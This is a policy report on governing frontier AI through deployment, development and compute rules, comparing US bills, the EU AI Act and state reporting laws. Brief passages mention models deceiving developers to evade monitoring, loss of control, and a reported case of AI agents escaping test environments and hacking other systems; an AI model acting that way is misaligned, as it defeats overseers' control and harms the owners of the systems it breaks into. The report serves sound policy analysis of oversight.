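# Governing the deployment, development and computing power of frontier AI

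## The three points at which frontier AI can be governed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can afford to train them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The report, which draws on more than 100 experts, also covers the dangers that worry governments, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems.

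Governments can act on frontier AI models at three points, which policy writers often call levers. Deployment governance means rules on releasing a model to outside users and on its use afterwards. Development governance means rules on training a model and on using it inside the company that developed it. Compute governance works through computing power: chips, data centres, cloud services and the amount of calculation that goes into a model.

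### A model's life, from chips to copies

The levers differ in what a rule takes hold of, and in who has it at the time.

| Stage | What a rule can act on | Who holds it | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting chips | Chips, data centres, cloud accounts | Chip makers, data-centre owners, cloud providers | Compute |
| Training | The training run and the data | The developer, often on a cloud provider's machines | Development, compute |
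| Testing | Test results, access to the unreleased model | The developer and any outside testers it admits | Development; deployment, where release depends on the result |
| Use inside the company | The model's permissions and safeguards | The developer | Development |
| Release | The decision to sell access or publish the model | The developer | Deployment |
| Use by customers | Accounts, queries, safeguards | The developer, businesses that build on the model, cloud providers | Deployment, compute |
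| Copying | Very little, once a copy is out | Anyone with a copy | Earlier rules on security and release |

Work on a frontier model begins with chips. Compute means computing power or, for a given model, the amount of calculation used to train or run it. That amount is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single sum or product of two numbers. The total is easily confused with the speed, which is measured in operations per second. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used both. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days,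 to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A few large companies own their chips, but most developers rent them, and in 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market outside China. There is even less choice further up the supply chain, where Sastry and colleagues counted fewer than three suppliers at several critical steps, including chip design and production. A rule about chips therefore affects chip suppliers and the companies that rent chips out, as well as developers.

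Training comes next. Pre-training uses the most compute, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months while the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the network's nodes affect one another. For most purposes the weights are the model, since anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Developers then refine the weights in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Training and testing therefore overlap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which models some of its proposed institutions on nuclear arms control, suggests running safety evaluations during training as well as after it, to catch threats earlier.

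A developer's own staff are often the first people to use a new model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The internal version can differ a good deal from the one customers get. Developers may leave out safeguards so that the model complies with any request, and they may let it change experimental code or start training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Despite its name, internal deployment belongs with development governance, because the staff, machines and records are all inside the company and there are no customers to notice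 a fault.

Release gives outsiders access to the model. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. After release, most of the computing is inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but users ask for so many that most AI compute already went to inference by 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the cloud companies that host training also host inference, so rules on compute can apply to both. It adds that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

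Control over a model is mostly lost once it is copied. Nobody can recall open weights after publication, and thieves can steal closed ones. Developers can also imitate a stronger model through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of the stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

### Why development needs rules of its own

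Most product regulation focuses on the product in use. Regulators restrict the sale of goods that fail a specification, or the law holds manufacturers liable for harm their goods cause. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues concluded that the same approach would not protect against the most severe risks from frontier AI.

Part of their argument is that a regulator can hardly tell which computers are running a model, because a single copy needs relatively little compute. Copies spread when someone shares the weights online, and hackers or insiders can steal weights that the developer meant to keep private. The new holders may be criminals or hostile states, whom legal penalties deter less.

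The size of the harm a model causes may have little to do with how widely a company deploys it or for what purpose. If one user designs a new pathogen with it, the design can travel anywhere. A model that could hack through networks might spread like a computer worm. Such harm could also arise when a company uses the model only internally, and might be worse then, because the model could more easily reach private code and its own weights.

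The point about hidden copies applies fully to open-weight and stolen models. A closed model on known servers is not hard to find, and deployment rules can do a lot to control it. But closed models are the ones worth stealing, and release rules do not yet apply to a model stolen before its release. In 2024, the point about internal use was closer to a forecast. By January 2026, Kwon and Casper could cite the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had reported that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had announced the goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither statement is evidence of harm, but they do mean that capable models with access to private code, the situation that worried Sastry and colleagues, had become part of ordinary work.

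Rules on development would have precedents outside consumer goods. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. They argue that AI laws are based on assumptions carried over from ordinary product markets, where risk comes from use outside the company and duties begin when a product enters the market.

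Rules on development could not replace rules on deployment either, because some harms depend on what people do with a model. Bengio and colleagues report signs of growing loneliness among a small minority of the tens of millions of people who use "AI companion" apps, and a tendency to trust automated answers without checking them enough. An inspector would struggle to detect either by examining a training run. They also warn that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, so monitoring has to continue after release.

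Treating compute as a separate lever is more a matter of taste. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts only development and deployment, and treats computing power as an input to development, like data. The argument for separating it is that different companies hold the chips, and the chips serve both stages. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count, trace and withhold, whereas data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy. Control over compute is most effective for very large training runs and weak for a single copy of a model already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues find that distillation and decentralised training have made many AI projects less dependent on large, centralised computing facilities, which may be weakening this lever somewhat.

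### The five parts of a rule

To make a rule at any of these three points, a government has to settle who is covered, what they must show, what counts as safe enough, who decides, and what happens on failure. Narayanan and colleagues analyse proposals using a similar set of questions (why govern, what, who and how) and call a goal without means "merely an aspiration". Their questions are good for exposing a proposal's assumptions, but they don't separately cover the pass mark or the penalty, and a safety rule without those can be hard to enforce.

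Aircraft type certification has all five parts. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the certifying. A type certificate approves a design, not an individual aircraft, and the rule covers whoever applies for one, normally the manufacturer.

According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the FAA first sets the "certification basis", the regulations that the design has to meet, and adds special conditions where a feature is new. For each regulation, the applicant drafts a plan specifying the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance, and the FAA evaluates the plan. The applicant then supplies engineering data and safety assessments, and conducts extensive ground and flight tests.

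*System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) defines what counts as safe enough for large passenger aircraft. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must not result from a single fault, and it must be "extremely improbable", meaning it is not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. The standard is less strict for less severe failures. A hazardous failure, which might kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers, must be "extremely remote", meaning it may happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet.

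The FAA decides whether to certify an aircraft. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, its Administrator must issue the certificate on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the standards. The Administrator must also carry out, or require from the applicant, any tests he or she considers necessary. The FAA has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists for this and related work, and the law lets it delegate some of the checking to approved organisations, including manufacturers.

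The applicant must correct any fault found in testing. If the design never passes, it gets no type certificate. Its aircraft then cannot get the airworthiness certificates they each need, because the U.S. Code requires them to conform to a type certificate.

Aircraft certification is slow and fallible. The FAA says certifying a new type takes between five and nine years. It spent about five years on the Boeing 737 MAX, a modified version of an older design, and its experts flight-tested the flight-control system, including the MCAS software. Investigators later linked that software to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

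Aircraft regulators also have decades of experience to draw on. The FAA established its earlier safety criteria for aircraft systems in 1970, and cited accidents and incidents in service as a reason for revising them in 2024. Nobody has comparable service records for frontier models. An aircraft design also changes little while inspectors examine it, whereas developers can alter an internal model continuously, with no release date to separate one version from the next. Of the five parts, the definition of "safe enough" is probably the hardest to apply to AI.

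### Four steps from a goal to a draft

A proposal can name its lever and still be too vague to argue about. A scale from an online forum exchange in 2023 sorts proposals into four steps by how much of the detail their authors have worked out:

1. A bare goal. Example: nobody should build a very powerful AI whose aims conflict with human ones.
2. A goal with rough means. Example: governments should prevent such an AI through safety tests and the monitoring of compute, or perhaps by banning national projects in favour of a single international one.
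3. A goal with a developed approach and some open details. Example: developers should need a licence for any model above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute at which legal duties begin, but the proposers have not yet settled the number.
4. A draft that people can debate clause by clause. Example: developers should need a licence above a stated number of FLOP, and here are drafts of the forms they would fill in.

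A rule can rank high on this scale and still be incomplete. The example at step 4 specifies who is covered and part of what they must show, but it could easily leave out how safe a model must be to get the licence. The aircraft rules reach step 4 and also have all five parts.

In 2023 some people working on AI policy complained that their field had plenty of analysis but few concrete mechanisms. They saw little use in demanding that laboratories pass safety tests until someone had described the tests. Others thought political support was at least as scarce. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by the Institute for Law & AI, also found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. It estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the research, much of which is unpublished, so the shortage may have been less severe than it looked from outside.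 The following sections compare the complaint with the bills, frameworks and technical studies of 2025 and 2026.

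## Testing a model before release and the power to block it

A release gate is a rule that requires a developer to submit a model for testing before outsiders can use it, and that lets someone block the release. Aircraft certification works this way. In June 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a release gate for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Testing would be mandatory, and the government could block or reverse the release of models that miss high safety standards. Anthropic had until then mainly backed disclosure laws, reasoning that nobody in 2023 and 2024 could tell what form the risks would take, so early rules might create paperwork and miss the real dangers. Amodei's view changed after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that AI had become a matter of national strategy.

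Legislators who want to require testing before release have to decide which models to test, what the tests measure, who runs them, what result counts as a failure, who can block the release and how the developer can appeal. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 offer workable answers to most of these questions, but none sets a numerical limit on measured risk.

### What is in force and what is still a draft

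The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Several states have disclosure laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a federal executive order from the start of June 2026 that called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models before release.

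The voluntary approach lasted less than two weeks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. By 4 December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

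Two developers published their own plans in June. OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would require a government evaluation but let the developer decide whether to release the model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which sets out several ways for a government agency to block or deter unsafe models. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress. Politico published the draft in October, and safety advocates attacked it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of it.

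Congress has several draft bills but has passed none. The oldest is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, has been negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described that bill's reported terms in mid-September 2026, when no text was public. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

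Other drafts are now more active. In the House, Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Three other House members announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

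The European Union has gone further in law, though it does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, order a withdrawal or recall, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

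### Which models enter, and what the tests measure

Most of the drafts use training compute to decide which models they cover, sometimes combined with the developer's AI revenue or spending. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies above 10²⁶ operations, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*. Anthropic proposes a lower compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, but would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Senate negotiators were thinking of models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. OpenAI's blueprint also refers to the most capable models but, as Khan points out, does not define the threshold.

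Updates are harder to govern than first releases because developers change their models all the time. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs a new evaluation, but does not suggest any. Anthropic would require new documentation when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors in a covered risk area, or when the developer releases it with materially weaker safeguards. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it counts as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Officials would write the detailed criteria within 180 days.

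The tests cover different risks. The executive order's programme covers only hacking. Anthropic lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. OpenAI's list is similar, but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Hawley and Blumenthal propose that the Energy Department run standardised and classified tests. These would include attacks by red teams (groups that play the attacker to find weaknesses) as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies.

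A capability test measures the most a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguard test measures how hard it is for a determined user to reach those abilities in the released version. OpenAI's blueprint and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provide for both, and the power to block a release requires both. But Khan argues that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that even cyber and weapons testing lacks agreed methods. The duty to test would therefore cover some risks that have no accepted test.

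### Who tests, and who can refuse

The designs differ most in what happens after the results come in.

| Design | Who tests | What can stop a release | How the developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | A programme led by the National Security Agency, if the developer volunteers | Nothing in the programme itself | No need |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Nothing, beyond a wait for the evaluation | No need |
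| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, after one of four violations | Fast-tracked court review |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The developer's failure to take part | No procedure in the bill |
| Senate draft | Still in dispute in September | A government decision that the model is unsafe | Federal court |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Administrative hearing, then federal court |
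| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | A Commission measure restricting the model | EU courts |

OpenAI says CAISI should evaluate models and recommend mitigations, but should not approve or block models. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI ran out of time, staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Publicity and liability would remain and may be enough for most harms, but they are poorly suited to catastrophes because a lawsuit cannot undo an engineered epidemic. Khan also objects to the deadline because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

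The Hawley-Blumenthal bill bans developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the Energy Department's programme and hand over whatever the department requests, including source code, training data and weights. Anyone who releases a model without complying pays at least $1 million a day. The department writes a report on the model's risks, but a developer that has complied can release the model however serious those risks are. The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the department must recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing, and the programme ends after seven years.

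In Anthropic's framework a bad result can have consequences. Developers would assess their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then read the unredacted version, examine the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. A government agency would look through these papers for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
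2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards on.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer has corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Three of the four violations are procedural and so easy to prove. As written, the framework ties the evaluator's review to the six-monthly risk report and does not require a finished evaluation before each release. This makes it more like a regular inspection with a power of recall than the type certificate that Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests.

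The reported Senate draft combines a power to block with a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Klobuchar insisted that any deal require developers to test their models with government experts. In September the senators were still arguing over who should run the tests.

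The July version of the FRONTIER Act, explained in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. The largest developers must retain a licensed verifier, which reports to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, or a final order lasting up to 90 days and renewable only on a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation of an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

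In all of these designs, and in the EU's, a developer can release a model unless somebody acts to stop it. The MONITOR Act reverses that. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before release, so an overworked regulator would delay releases. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models both before the company uses them internally and before it sells them, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

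### How much risk is too much

Any power to block a release needs a threshold for unacceptable risk, and so far the drafts rely on adjectives to set it. Anthropic's framework uses "significant risk". OpenAI's blueprint uses "severe risk", and Khan notes that it never defines the term, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. The Commission needs a "serious" concern before it can order mitigation, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no threshold.

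Some of the bills use numbers to define catastrophic risk. Under the House text of the FRONTIER Act, it is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's leaked draft uses the same figures but also requires the risk to be imminent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). These figures set a minimum size for the harm but not a minimum probability, so the reader has to guess whether a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of 51 deaths would count as "material".

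Better capability tests would not fill the gap. Suppose a test shows that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. To turn that into a risk, an evaluator also needs to know how many people would try, how often they would get past the safeguards, and how much the model would improve their chances compared with what they could find elsewhere. In its simplest form:

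added attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in each one's chance of success

Some invented figures show how much safeguards matter. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with an attack and the safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get help. If that help raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the model adds about 0.0009 attacks a year, or one every 1,100 years. If the safeguards stop only 90%, a hundred people get help and the model adds one attack every 110 years, even though its capability score is the same. Even with a perfect estimate, someone with the authority to do so would have to decide whether one attack in 1,100 years is tolerable, because no experiment can show that.

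A numerical standard would first have to specify whether its limit applies to each model or to all models together. A limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years for each model allows one in 2,000 years if there are five models, and one in 20 years if there are five hundred. Regulators would then need an agreed method for estimating each term, and a rule for deciding which estimate to use when they differ by a factor of a hundred, as they easily could. The strength of safeguards is probably the easiest term to measure, but measuring it still takes a lot of work. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, they need around 30,000 failures in a row, and real attackers may think of something the testers did not. Estimating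 how many people would try is closer to guesswork. For loss of control, there is no agreed list of terms to multiply.

AI has no service records like those behind the aviation standard. A precise limit on its risk could therefore lead to falsely precise estimates, with a developer's consultants producing whatever number is needed to comply.

The FRONTIER Act uses a comparative standard instead of an absolute number for acceptable risk, and it comes closer to defining "safe enough" than anything else in these drafts. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This requires measuring benefits and deaths on one scale, which the bill does not provide. Taken literally, the standard could also be very permissive. If an official valued a life at $10 million,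 a model worth $50 billion a year to its users would pass with an expected toll of almost 5,000 deaths a year. Presumably nobody in Congress intends that, but only an upper limit on the risk would rule it out. The verdict also has limited force, because a model could fail the comparison without posing the "present or impending" catastrophic risk that an emergency order requires.

Regulators could instead assess how much risk a new model adds compared with those already on the market. This is easier to measure because testers can run the same tests on the new and existing models. But each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, so over many releases the risk could rise by more than any regulator would have approved at once.

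People also disagree about who should write the standard. The newsletter Policy Gradients praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical criteria out of the statute, since they would soon be wrong or irrelevant. Under the bill, verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence, and a Commerce Department official decides whether the plan is adequate. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies. Judging by Hashim and colleagues' account, the SAFE AI Act would set such standards, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has none.

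The worry that criteria will become obsolete is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason not to set an acceptable level of risk. Aircraft rules set the level but not the tests, so the methods can change while the standard remains. An AI law could do the same if legislators were willing to name a level.

### Incumbents, delay and political misuse

A common objection is that requiring tests before release protects established companies from new competitors. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets when it tries to reach the frontier. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI specifies neither. The usual reply is to exempt smaller firms. The July FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier only for developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion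 of AI spending, both counted over three years. This helps competition but weakens safety, because a model's ability to help make a weapon does not depend on its owner's revenue. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the Secretary issue emergency orders against any frontier developer, but the smaller ones would have no verifier to warn the Secretary of a danger.

Incumbents would have a subtler advantage that exemptions do not address. CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies it measures, and Khan thinks this gives them more lasting influence than the statute does, since whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Khan proposes letting companies contribute expertise while the public body publishes the methods, has outsiders validate them and keeps the final say.

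OpenAI's deadline responds to the objection that testing would delay releases. No AI developer could work to the timetable of aircraft certification, which takes years. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. A fixed deadline is a reasonable response, but what happens when it passes matters more. If the model is then released automatically, the public bears the risk of a slow regulator, whereas automatic refusal would harm the developer and its customers. Khan's extension would be a compromise between the two, if Congress also paid for enough testers to make extensions rare.

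Political misuse is the objection with the best recent evidence. Bullock leaves open whether the order against Fable 5 was wise, but criticises the government for using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. An official with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against a company that has displeased the president. However, the lack of a statute did not prevent this in June, and it let the government act without published criteria or a hearing.

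Anthropic's framework contains several safeguards against such abuse, which legislators could combine. Under court-only enforcement, the agency would have to sue to punish anyone, though in an emergency it could impose a temporary measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Under what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

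These protections have a drawback. If the agency may not use its own judgement, it cannot block a dangerous model that an evaluator wrongly passes, provided the paperwork is in order. Safety then depends heavily on the evaluators, and the leaked draft bill would have weakened them. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce would have no power to set standards for them or for what makes a model safe. To stop a model, the department would have to convince a federal court with a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would owe no deference to either. The court would have to weigh how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving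 the model on the market.

Anthropic defended the bill as "sensible policies" drawn from its June framework. Its head of federal affairs later conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough". Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government had already targeted. That is plausible, and it also explains why the draft would be a poor model for everyone else. A court that must decide a technical dispute from scratch, with no duty to defer to anyone's expertise, is unlikely to rule quickly.

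The FRONTIER Act addresses the same fear but lets the Secretary act first. The Secretary's order expires within weeks, must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and goes to Congress as well as the developer. Under the July version, this procedure would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably have prevented the government from using export controls against Fable 5, unless it had given another reason.

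## Reporting, monitoring and withdrawal after release

Officials who have the power to order a dangerous model off the market must first find out that it is dangerous. They can learn this from tests before release, but afterwards they depend on what the developer publishes, on accident reports, and on records of who is using the model and for what. Two American states have passed laws covering developers' publications and accident reports. AI companies already keep many of the usage records, for billing and to catch abuse, but lawmakers have given these records less attention. *Beyond Training* found that the main European, American and British rules that rely on compute thresholds attach no duties to inference.

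### What California and New York require

California enacted *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the final text matches California's. Illinois has since enacted a third law with the same main elements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

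The California and New York laws cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
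| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | The same |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
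| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed every two years; $1,000 for each day without it |

A safety framework is a company's written account of how it manages catastrophic risks. It has to cover the capabilities the company treats as dangerous, the precautions it takes, its use of outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. Once the framework is published, the state's Attorney General can enforce it, because a large developer that violates its own framework is breaking the law.

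The weakness of both laws is that developers write the frameworks they are held to. Neither law sets the danger thresholds, so a cautious developer with a strict framework takes on more legal risk than a careless one with a vague framework. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years.

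The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer that counts as "large". Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

An incident report under either law is short. It contains the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. To qualify as a "critical safety incident", an event has to be one of the following:

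1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

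Both laws leave out much of what a regulator would want to know early. If spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. New York's shorter deadline does not help, because it applies to the same narrow list of incidents.

The gap mattered within a year. In December 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage fits none of the law's first three categories, and the fourth requires the model to deceive its own developer.

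Legislators had narrowed the definition on purpose. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the late amendments, which limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. A narrow definition spares companies from reporting every unusual event and a small office from reading the reports. But disasters are rare, so a regulator that hears only about them learns slowly. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

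California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

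The reports also depend on the developer's honesty and attention, and employees can expose lapses in either. SB 53 protects staff who tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if their job involves managing the risk of such incidents. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections and dropped the outside audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

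### What officials can do with a report

Both offices must review the reports that developers send. California's Office of Emergency Services or Attorney General may send these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states share reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have.

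The public cannot get the reports through public-records requests and will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Because so few companies are covered, keeping a developer anonymous may require officials to remove most of the detail, including what would help its competitors avoid the same accident.

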